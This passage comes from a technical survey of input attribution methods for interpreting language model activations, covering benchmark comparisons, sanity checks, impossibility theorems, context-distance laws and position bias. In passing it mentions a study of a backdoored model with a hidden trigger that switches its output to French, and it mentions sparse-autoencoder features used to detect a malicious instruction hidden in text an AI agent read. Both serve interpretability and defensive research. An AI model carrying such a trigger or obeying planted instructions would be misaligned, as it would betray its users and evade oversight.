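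| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP came first on all three datasets, and Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models. Its lead was large on IMDb, where the evidence is spread over many words, but small on SQuAD, where averaged attention weights did nearly as well. On Known 1000, the last layer's attention scored slightly better on disruption (5.26 against LTP's 5.79), so LTP's advantage there comes from recovery.

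The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, RelP or any method based on removal, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on the methods most similar to it. It does give some evidence on how to divide credit between content and matching, for which UNPACK uses equal thirds. When Jantsch and colleagues varied the division on Known 1000, token scores did best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, while scores for heads and neurons did best with about 20%.

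The results also conflict with other tests. In the DePass paper's experiments, the method was good at finding the important words in short factual prompts, but here it did worse than random on film reviews. This may be partly because its softmax shares get flatter as the text gets longer. Information Flow Routes nearly matched UNPACK on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random on two of these three datasets. A method's rank on one model and one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about its rank elsewhere.

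### RelP and integrated gradients for neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on neurons instead of tokens, in their paper on neuron circuits. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb form after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong forms, kept the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, and set all others to their average activations. If $m$ is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

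$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing kept and 4.2 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.8. They also removed the circuit from the otherwise intact model, to check that little of the behaviour was left. (They call this second measure completeness, but it has nothing to do with whether scores add up.)

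With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to reach the same faithfulness, and it required ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP. RelP also did better when the baselines were zeros instead of matched sentences. It gave no improvement for sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream.

This is good evidence that RelP is useful in practice, but the test covers only one version of integrated gradients. That version moves each neuron's own activation from the baseline to its actual value in only ten steps. Moving the embeddings along the path instead, with enough steps to pass the completeness check, might give better scores.

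Arora and colleagues did use internal targets in one part of the study, where they connected neurons by scoring how much each one contributes to another's activation. They selected about 100,000 connections using a version of RelP that counts only direct effects, and keeping these preserved over 80% of the behaviour. Integrated gradients did worse. But they judged the connections by the model's verb choice, so an error in one neuron's scores could go unnoticed if it had little effect on the verb.

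### Planted causes

Masking tests never establish what the correct scores are. An experimenter can get closer to knowing them by training a model to depend on particular tokens. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to sentiment and toxicity datasets and made the label depend on them. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In a harder case, a token counted only if a second one was also present, and in another, the order of two tokens mattered.

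The trained models had learned the rule. On texts where the planted tokens determined the label, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models without this training were right 50% of the time. A good method should therefore rank the planted tokens at the top.

For BERT, the length of the gradient found the shortcut tokens almost perfectly, with precision of at least 0.99 on seven of nine datasets and never below 0.87. Gradient times input reached only 0.29 to 0.59. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave exactly the same precision as gradient times input, probably because BERT normalizes its embeddings immediately, which cancels most of the scaling along the path. With an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient times input did better. It found every one-token shortcut, while gradient length often found only one token of a two-token shortcut.

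These experiments establish which tokens the model uses, but only for an artificial rule that it learned very thoroughly. Natural dependencies may work differently, and plain gradients did no better than random in two of the three tests on Llama 3.1. The two studies may also have turned the gradient vector into a single score in different ways. Bastings and colleagues found that averaging the vector's entries instead of taking its length reduced precision for BERT to below 0.5.

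The location of the evidence in a text doesn't establish which tokens the model uses. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined an excerpt from a story to a science passage that answered a question, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the passage. But a model may not need the passage if it learned in training that, for example, photosynthesis takes place in leaves. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the measure subtracts one share of the attribution from another and so cannot exceed 1, yet HETA scores 5.10 on Llama. They also used the soft tests, but without Huang and Chan's correction.

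Planted causes can also test attribution scores for internal features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a model with a hidden trigger that makes it continue in French. Some late-layer features can get high attribution for the French output because they help produce French words, even though changing them doesn't control the trigger's effect. High attribution alone therefore doesn't prove control, although this example concerns features' effects on the output rather than which tokens activate them.

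### Known circuits

Researchers have also worked out some mechanisms in ordinary models by direct intervention. The best known completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Jantsch and colleagues used this task to compare LTP's scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 with the effects of activation patching, which replaces a head's activation and runs the rest of the model. The scores and effects correlated at 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. They attribute this to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise.

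This avoids artificial training, but it covers few mechanisms. The known answers also come from interventions, so they favour methods that predict the effects of interventions. They are usually lists of attention heads, which don't show how much each name contributes to an activation, and a token-level test would require that information.

### Randomizing the model

Scores should change when the model's weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also retrained models on randomly permuted labels. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed, so its maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

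With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. The maps still looked similar because both methods multiply by the input, which keeps the outline of a bird, for example, visible. The same could happen in text if tokens with long embedding vectors get large scores regardless of what the model computes. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which integrated-gradients scores for a BERT classifier looked arbitrary as soon as the first layer was randomized.

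Failing the randomization check doesn't prove that a method is wrong. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that the similarity between maps can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives when the upper layers are random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on specially designed images. Relevance propagation can still fail, however. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from one variant had a rank correlation near 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of an image model were randomized. Passing the check also proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

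For an activation, the tester has to randomize the layers below it, because the layers above cannot affect it. But the neuron or feature then computes something different, and an autoencoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) avoids this problem by training new autoencoders on randomized versions of the Pythia models. A language model then tried to identify which texts activated each feature from a description of that feature. The results were similar for trained and random models. The experiment tests descriptions rather than token scores, but it means that a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned.

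### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on scores that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

For a function of one input, completeness forces the input's score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, the change from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. The score is then 1 whether the function is rising at 1, flat there, or falling after an earlier peak. Two functions that are identical near 1 can also have different scores if their values differ at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend these examples to many inputs.

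Their theorem covers any test that uses only the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as whether the function depends on a token or not:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test guaranteed to detect 80% of real dependencies can raise a false alarm in 80% of cases where there is no dependency, which is no better than guessing. Both rates are worst-case values over all models that fit each behaviour.

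The proof assumes that the input can vary within some range and that the baseline lies outside it. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually meet this condition. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients for sufficiently small changes to the input, because a gradient measures the effect of such changes. In experiments on tables and images, integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing. Gradients sometimes did better on tables, but not on images.

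The theorem also applies to a neuron's activation, which is a function of the embeddings, wherever the layers below the neuron are flexible enough. Tokens are discrete, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to inputs with more than a few possible values. An integrated-gradients score of zero for "coffee" therefore does not establish that replacing it with "tea" would leave the activation unchanged. They suggest running the model on the changed inputs, which an analyst with access to the activations can do. The theorem doesn't cover single removal, which is not complete, or relevance propagation, which can lose part of the total to constants, but this is no evidence that either method is more reliable.

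*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later result with a similar name, matters less here. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. The result depends on having several equally good models that rely on different inputs. An analyst explaining an activation has one fixed model, so the theorem matters only if the explanation should also hold after retraining.

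### Masking tests for an activation

The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests need few changes when the target is an internal activation. The activating token has to stay in place because the tester reads the activation at its position, so its own contribution needs a separate test, such as replacing it with another word. For an autoencoder feature, the value before ReLU is the better target, as in the adaptation of AT2. Masking the same number of randomly chosen tokens can serve as the control.

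The evidence for internal targets is more scattered than the evidence for outputs. The earlier tests of DePass, Neuron to Graph and attribution graphs each support one method on its own kind of target. None compares derivatives, decomposition and removal on the same activations, so the rankings from output tests are at best a rough guide to which method to try first.

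## How far back activations depend on the text

Knowing how far back driving tokens usually lie helps an analyst decide how much of a text to score. Scoring only the last 20 tokens will miss a driving token 300 positions back, but scoring every token of a long document by removal takes many more runs. Researchers have measured this distance for both models' predictions and their internal activations. The two measurements can differ because a neuron can respond to the topic of a whole page and still have little effect on the next word.

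### Recurrent networks

Early measurements used LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave a trained LSTM only the most recent part of each text and recorded its perplexity, a measure of prediction error. With the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 tokens of Wikipedia articles, perplexity was only about 1% higher than with the full text. The amount of text the model used varied widely by word, from only the last 10 tokens for determiners such as "the" to more than 200 for infrequent words.

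They also shuffled parts of a 300-token context. Shuffling all the tokens more than 50 back made no difference to the error, but replacing them with unrelated text increased it. The LSTM therefore used the distant words as a rough indication of the topic and ignored their order.

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long each unit's activation in an LSTM depended on earlier text. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced only the first part of each with random passages from elsewhere in the novel. A unit's timescale was roughly how many words into the second part the difference between its activations with the original and replaced first parts took to halve. About 70% of the 635 units had a timescale under 3 words, and about 13% had one over 7 words. Some units' activations still differed considerably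 after 20 words, but the experiment could not measure dependence that lasted much longer because the second parts were often not much longer than 25 words. When the first part ended with a full stop instead of a comma, most units showed little dependence on it.

### Word swaps in transformers

A transformer can attend to any earlier token, so its design doesn't force distant words to matter less. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, found that a unit in GPT-2 with random weights depended about equally on all earlier words, while the trained model behaved very differently.

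They replaced one word at a time in 600-word texts with another word that was likely in its place. If $a$ is a unit's activation on the original text and $a^{k*}$ its activation after a swap at position $k$, the influence of a word $\Delta$ positions back is

$$\theta(\Delta) = \text{average of } \big|a(k+\Delta) - a^{k*}(k+\Delta)\big|$$

over many texts and swaps, divided by its value at $\Delta = 0$. This is single removal with a plausible replacement, averaged by distance. A mixture of two curves fitted the results best:

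$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The first term is a power law, which falls quickly at the start but has a long tail. The second is exponential and soon becomes negligible. The median unit's power-law share $c$ rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Both terms also fell more slowly in later layers, as $a$ dropped from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, and $b$ from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6.

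Rounded values from early and later layers give these influences, relative to a swap at the unit's own position:

| Distance of the swapped word | Early ($c=0.1$, $a=1$, $b=4.4$) | Late ($c=0.25$, $a=0.5$, $b=0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.02% | 1.1% |

A single word 100 positions back has little influence even in a late layer, but there are many such words, so their influence can add up. Skrill and Norman-Haignere estimate that the power-law part of the window outweighs the exponential part 20 to 1 in the last layer. They found a similar shift towards the power law in LLaMA.

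These curves may understate how much some features depend on distant text. Replacing a word with a likely alternative often preserves the topic, and swapping one word at a time misses causes that appear more than once in the text. The curves also average over all of a unit's activations, whereas an analyst usually cares about the few texts where a feature is strongly active.

Sentence boundaries, as well as distance, affect how much an earlier word influences an activation. In texts made of five unrelated 12-word sentences, swapping a word had less effect in the later layers if the word was in an earlier sentence than if it was equally far back in the current sentence. The researchers had removed all punctuation and capitals, so the model had to infer the boundaries. The effect also appeared in natural paragraphs, though it was somewhat weaker.

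Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found that sentence boundaries also affect predictions. They compared GPT-2's and Qwen2.5's predictions from the full text with their predictions from a window of 1 to 20 words. The difference shrank as the window grew, and fell sharply once the window included the whole current sentence. But the drop nearly disappeared when they deleted the last punctuation mark. Internal units may therefore register sentence boundaries that have little effect on the predicted next word unless punctuation marks them.

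### How local are the neurons of Llama 3.1?

In *ADAG*, a paper mainly about grouping and describing neurons, Arora and colleagues used input attribution to measure how far back neuron activations depend on the text. They chose 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each neuron, they took the 20 examples with the strongest activations, for both signs, and calculated how much of the attribution fell on the preceding $k$ tokens.

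The preceding 8 tokens were enough only in the first three layers, and fell further short in later ones. This is good evidence that short excerpts often leave out part of the cause, but weaker evidence of how far back the causes lie, because the documents were too short for a driving token to be more than 127 positions away. The sample also contained at most 128,000 tokens, so a neuron that responds to something rare may never have been strongly active in it.

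All the scores come from one method, RelP with frozen attention. Measuring the effect of removing tokens might give a different profile. Arora and colleagues also left out the BOS token, which received most of the attribution in later layers, so their result for those layers describes only how the remaining minority is distributed.

Neurons in early layers depend mostly on nearby text but can affect predictions much further on. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time. Neurons in later layers depend on a wider span of text and tend to affect predictions closer to their own position.

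### Neurons that respond to a bag of words

Some first-layer neurons are an exception to this local pattern, at least in GPT-2 Small. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found hundreds that respond to general properties of the surrounding text, such as whether it is about astronomy or written in British English. They get this information from six of the layer's twelve attention heads, which spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens.

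In these heads, the attention weight on position $i$ is approximately

$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, q(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, q(x_j)}$$

where $p_i$ depends only on the position and $q(x_i)$ only on the word there. (Both also depend slightly on the token doing the attending, which Gibson fixes as "the".) The denominator averages over dozens of words, so it varies little from one text to another. Gibson therefore measures it once, on a single calibration text, and treats it as a constant. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input then becomes

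$$\sum_i p_i\, s(x_i)$$

where $s(x)$ is a fixed number for each word in the vocabulary. This is a weighted bag of words: the order of the words matters only because nearer ones count for more. Each term is also an input attribution score for one token, and the analyst can calculate it without running the model on the text.

One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "BBC" and "Melbourne" are among the words that raise its input most, while "favor", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. It was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the model's weights rather than from examples.

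No single token drives such a neuron. If $p_i$ falls exponentially with a decay constant of 50 tokens, the nearest token has about 2% of the positional weight and the last 50 together have 63%. Replacing one British spelling would barely change the activation, but replacing all of them could turn the neuron off. An analyst who looks only for large individual scores could conclude that nothing in the text explains the activation.

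The approximation is fairly accurate, with a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contribution on 1,000 random web texts. It does worse on texts with an unusual proportion of common function words, such as the Bible, where it underestimated the contribution to a neuron for religious text. It also covers only the first layer and doesn't transfer easily to models like Llama. Their rotary position encoding can make a head attend more to one word than another at some distances and less at others, so the weight no longer splits neatly into $p_i$ and $q(x_i)$.

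These neurons are consistent with the result for Llama, because Arora and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen neurons, while Gibson searched for the ones most sensitive to broad context. A layer where most neurons depend only on nearby text may still contain some that depend on broader context.

### Features that persist

Activations at different positions in a text are strongly correlated. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that a context of 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance of an activation in two pretrained models.

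In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) looked for the same effect in individual sparse autoencoder features. They took every token where a feature was active and measured how strongly the residual stream still pointed in the feature's decoder direction $\tau$ tokens later. If the projection onto that direction averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature is active, and 2 sixteen tokens later, the persistence at $\tau = 16$ is $(2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$.

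In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, median persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ and was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. On that curve, persistence at 512 tokens is 14% of its value at one token. When Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents as a control, persistence fell faster, roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$.

A feature can stay active over a long passage without depending on the start of it. A coffee feature, for example, can stay active for a whole page because the model carries forward information from the first mention of coffee, or because the page keeps mentioning it. The control that joins sentences from different documents removes both causes, so it can't distinguish them. To do that, an analyst would have to remove the early mentions and keep the later ones.

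Ordinary sparse autoencoders encode each position separately. Luo and colleagues trained a new kind in which each feature also has a state $s$ that carries over from one token to the next:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,(a_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's new activation at token $t$, and the state moves a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way towards it. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. Each feature has its own $\lambda$, learned in training. The state follows the current token when $\lambda$ is near 0 and changes slowly when $\lambda$ is near 1.

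Most features were fast, and a small number were slow. The fast features often respond to specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the word "In" at the start of a sentence. The slow ones respond to broader subjects. For example, a cosmology feature in Gemma has $\lambda = 0.918$, the highest value among the published examples.

Even with this value, the state halves about every 8 tokens without new activations and falls to roughly 1% after 50. Such a feature can follow a subject over hundreds of tokens only if it keeps firing. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the carried state and repeated activation contribute to long-lasting signals. In one experiment, they used slow features to detect a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent had read. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow features still carried a clearer signal than the alternatives, though decay alone would have erased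 the state of a feature with $\lambda = 0.918$ by then. The model's own activations must therefore also supply the information, which attention can retrieve from the earlier text.

Slow features fire disproportionately often on punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features on nouns. A comma can therefore activate a feature about the subject of a whole passage. Slow features are also harder to describe from their top excerpts, and in Gemma the descriptions scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones.

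### The 1/distance law

The clearest numerical rule for how far back context matters comes from predictions. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to measure how much ordered text helps prediction at each distance. He took a 30-token passage from the middle of each of 449 documents and gave the model the text before it, doubling the length from 1 token to 1,024. At each length, he also gave the model the same preceding tokens in random order.

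The influence $P(d)$ at distance $d$ is how much more each added token lowers perplexity when the text is in order than when it is shuffled. If extending the context from 64 to 128 tokens lowers perplexity by 0.64 with the text in order and by 0.32 with it shuffled, then $P = (0.64 - 0.32)/64 = 0.005$ at a distance of about 90 tokens (the geometric mean of 64 and 128).

Across ten collections of written and spoken text, from English novels to Turkish talks, $P(d)$ fell approximately as $1/d^{\alpha}$, with an average $\alpha$ of 1.04. It was near zero on random sequences of tokens, so giving the model more input doesn't by itself produce the pattern. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

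If the exponent is exactly 1, a token 100 positions back has a tenth of the influence of a token 10 positions back, but there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. The two effects cancel. For a context of 1,000 tokens weighted by $1/d$, the weights add up to 7.49, and the shares are:

| Tokens, counted backwards | Share of the total | Average share per token |
|---|---|---|
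| The nearest | 13% | 13% |
| The nearest 10 | 39% | 3.9% |
| 11 to 100 | 30% | 0.34% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 31% | 0.03% |

The farthest 900 tokens together have more than twice the weight of the nearest token, but none of them would stand out in a list of scores.

These shares are only illustrative. Barenholtz fitted the law from 10 tokens outward, because shuffling one or two tokens means little. The figures for the nearest tokens are therefore extrapolated. The exponent also depends on the unit of measurement. It averages 1.18 with log-probability instead of perplexity, which would reduce the share of the farthest 900 tokens from 31% to 18%.

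More importantly, the law describes predictions averaged over many texts, not activations. One neuron may depend entirely on the previous word and another on a heading 600 tokens back. Subtracting the result for shuffled text also removes any benefit from vocabulary alone, which is the kind of information Gibson's neurons use. The law could therefore understate the reach of a feature that responds to topic or style.

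Barenholtz also shuffled only a distant stretch of text and left everything nearer in order. This still made predictions worse at every distance he tested, whereas in the LSTM, word order beyond 50 tokens had made no difference. The effect shrank faster than $1/d$, so the long tail doesn't come mainly from word order within distant passages. When he removed whole sentences one at a time, he found that about 90% of those within the last 32 tokens helped the prediction, as did 55% to 60% of those more than 500 tokens back. The distant influence was therefore spread over many sentences rather than concentrated in a few.

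In an experiment like the one on Llama's neurons, cutting the documents short can make a neuron look more local than it is. If a neuron's attribution followed the same $1/d$ weights, the preceding 8 tokens would receive 50% of it in a context of 128 tokens, but only 36% in a context of 1,000.

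## Why long contexts distort the scores

A token hundreds of positions back can drive an activation and still get a low attribution score, partly because of how transformers carry information and partly because of how attribution methods turn that information into scores.

### The direct path from the activating token

The activating token's embedding enters the residual stream at the position where the feature is computed, so it can reach the feature by addition alone. Information from every other token has to pass through at least one attention step, and often several, and each step multiplies what it copies by a weight that is usually well below one.

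Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses a simple model to calculate how much this matters. It leaves out the MLPs and lets every position attend equally to itself and all earlier positions, which is roughly what a transformer does before training. If $M$ holds these weights ($M_{ij} = 1/i$ for $j \le i$) and $\alpha$ is attention's share of each layer's output, one layer passes on influence according to

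$$N = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha M$$

The last row of $N^H$ gives each token's influence on the final position after $H$ layers. With two layers and $\alpha = 1/2$, the shares are:

| Token | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The last, where the feature fires | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| The one before it | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| One in the middle | 0.68% | 0.07% |
| The first | 1.8% | 0.24% |

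Whatever the words mean, the last token keeps its one-quarter share however long the text gets, while a token in the middle loses nine tenths of its share.

The calculated profile matched that of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with a rank correlation of 0.99. In the trained version, averaged over 200 texts of 2,048 tokens, the two ends still had more influence than the middle, but the profile also had sharp spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the joins, so the model had learned to treat boundaries specially. Influence here is the length of a derivative averaged over many texts, so a particular feature may not follow the same pattern.

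Attention rollout can err in the other direction, by giving the direct path too little weight. It weights attention and the residual stream equally, so after 24 layers the direct path retains only $(1/2)^{24}$, or about 6 parts in 100 million. If attention's real share were 5% per layer, the direct path would retain 29%. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues estimate the share separately for each layer from the vectors that attention and the residual stream contribute. They compared the resulting profiles with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the weight would have to move to make two profiles match, was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for rollout without a residual stream. The improvement over rollout with equal weights was about as large.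 But the method corrects an average profile over many texts, so it doesn't identify which tokens drive a particular activation.

The activating token's direct contribution to a single activation is usually real, but it may not explain why the feature is active in this text. For example, "Africa" contributes the same embedding to the coffee feature in "zebras from Africa", where the feature stays off. An analyst can therefore list the activating token separately and rank only the others, or subtract the scores measured on a similar text where the feature is off.

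Comparing each token's score with the average score at its distance also helps, because it removes a general preference for recent tokens. Without such a correction, recency can dominate the ranking, as in the GPT-2 case study below. Chowdhury cites a 2024 study of attention that provides some evidence for this approach. Hsieh and colleagues subtracted the purely positional part of a model's attention, and the model then made better use of the middle of its context.

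### Why the BOS token scores so high

The first token also has an advantage because more routes lead from it to the activation. With two attention layers, information from token $j$ can reach position $n$ through any position from $j$ to $n$, so there are $n - j + 1$ routes. In a 100-token text, the first token has 100 routes to the final position, the 50th has 51 and the last has one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this bias toward early positions grows as layers are added.

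The residual stream limits the effect. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that in an idealized, infinitely deep model, later tokens keep some influence if attention's share in each layer, summed over all layers, is finite. If the sum is infinite, all influence ends up at the first token.

Another reason is that heads in trained models often attend to BOS when no other token is relevant, because their attention weights must sum to one even then. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Arora and colleagues suspect this is why BOS received most of the attribution in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but they don't measure what their profiles lose by leaving BOS out.

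Dropping BOS can hide an important effect. No token comes before BOS, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text. A head therefore always copies the same content from it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the rest of the text. Suppose the other tokens contribute nothing and a head has these values along a feature's direction:

| | Weight on BOS | BOS contributes (projected value −5) | Weight on "coffee" | "coffee" contributes (projected value 1) | Total |
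|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text without "coffee" | 0.9 | −4.5 | – | – | −4.5 |
| Text with "coffee" | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The word "coffee" raises the total by 4.8, but with frozen attention it scores only 0.8. The other 4.0 arises because "coffee" draws attention away from BOS, which was suppressing the feature. A profile that left out BOS would not show this.

The analyst can fix this by putting the BOS score in a separate column and comparing it with its usual value on other texts. Here it is −0.5 instead of −4.5, which suggests that some token has changed where the head attends. If the BOS score hardly varies between texts, it acts as a constant term, and dropping it sacrifices only completeness.

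### Many small contributions

People and explaining models are usually shown only the tokens whose scores exceed some threshold. In *ADAG*, the explaining model gets each text with brackets around these tokens. Arora and colleagues tried thresholds that guaranteed at least 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 different highlighted strings, and the descriptions were most accurate when the minimum was one. But the prompts were short questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in which a few words matter far more than the rest. A minimum of one could work badly for a feature that responds to the style of a whole page, or for one whose scores follow the 1/distance law, because no distant token would pass the threshold.

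Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because errors in the scores can be larger than the contributions. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.01 to an activation of 10, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, then the standard deviation of the error is five times each token's contribution.

| Scores added up over | True contribution | Standard deviation of the error |
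|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 1.6 |

The highest single score would be about 0.17, and chance alone would determine which token got it. The total is still fairly accurate because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. Summing the scores over sentences, paragraphs or ranges of distance before applying a threshold therefore reveals contributions spread across many tokens.

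This works only if the scores keep their signs. The absolute values in this example add up to about 41, so if they were used instead, roughly three quarters of the apparent attribution would be noise. Percentages of "total attribution" in long texts are therefore suspect.

Errors that all go in one direction don't cancel. The softmax rule in DePass produces errors of this kind. In the earlier example, where only one of ten tokens contributed to a neuron's input, that token got 69% of the output. Among 1,000 tokens, it would get only 2%. The other 999 would together get 98%, making the irrelevant text look like the main cause.

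### Commas and names that stand for earlier text

By the middle layers, the vector at a comma or a name can contain information about the whole clause before it. A later head can copy this information from the comma to the activating token. Attention weights and single-head contributions at the activating token then point to the comma, and the words that supplied the information get no score.

Relevance propagation and DePass avoid this problem because they trace contributions all the way to the embeddings. But they also stop early when the model has written part of the text itself. Each word it wrote is fed back in as an ordinary input with its own embedding, and a backward pass cannot cross the discrete step of choosing that word.

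*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which multiplies scores along paths.

1. Any attribution method scores every generated token against all the tokens before it.
2. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides each token's incoming scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. This gives a matrix $A$.
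3. It multiplies the scores along each path and adds up all the paths with the same formula as attribution graphs, $Y = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
4. The row of $Y$ for the token in question contains the scores of the prompt tokens.

The nodes here are tokens instead of internal features. In their experiments, Walker and Ewetz use whole sentences to save computation.

Suppose a prompt states that Ana has three boxes of four cups each and gives two cups away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10".

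| Source | Direct score for "3 × 4 = 12" | Direct score for "12 − 2 = 10" | CAGE score for "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Four cups in each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two cups given away | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "3 × 4 = 12" | – | 0.6 | – |

The direct scores leave out two of the three facts behind the answer. CAGE recovers them by passing on the intermediate result's score of 0.6.

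Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on similar problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using five attribution methods and four models. They measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With scores from sentence removal on Llama 3 8B, the proportion rose from 0.262 to 0.437, but with integrated gradients it fell from 0.160 to 0.151. This measure favours evenly spread scores, which adding up many paths tends to produce. But CAGE also did better in all 120 tests that removed the highest-scoring sentences first, by an average of 11% to 16%.

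Repeated tracing matters more as the chain of messages gets longer. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution repeatedly to conversations with AI agents, tracing each of the agent's messages back to the messages it relied on. Ordinary attribution gave a nonzero score to fewer than 20% of the true sources that were two steps back, while repeated tracing gave one to over half of the true sources at every depth. Repeated tracing also raised F1 for the links between messages by 23 to 44 percentage points when the underlying method was averaged attention or AT2.

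However, tracing also helped a scorer that only compares the meaning of messages, without using the model's internals. On one dataset, tracing raised the share of sources this scorer found from 39.8% to 76.5%. Much of the benefit must therefore come from following the structure of the conversation. Finding the right source also doesn't prove that the path shows how the model used it.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that reason about images, also gives credit to the tokens in between. Its basic score for a token is

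$$(1 + \text{incoming})\times\text{outgoing}$$

where "incoming" adds up all the paths that reach the token from earlier ones, and "outgoing" adds up all the paths from it to the target. If all paths count equally, "3 × 4 = 12" scores (1 + 1) × 0.6 = 1.2 in the example, and the boxes score (1 + 0) × 0.3 = 0.3. This ranking shows where influence converged, while CAGE's prompt scores show where it came from.

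Path scores are sensitive to normalization. If each token's incoming scores added up to 1.5 instead of 1, the total would grow by half at every step and be 58 times too large after ten steps. If they added up to 0.5, the total would shrink to about a thousandth over the same ten steps. Negative scores can also distort the result. Each one flips the sign of the product along its path, and paths with opposite signs can cancel out, hiding a real source.

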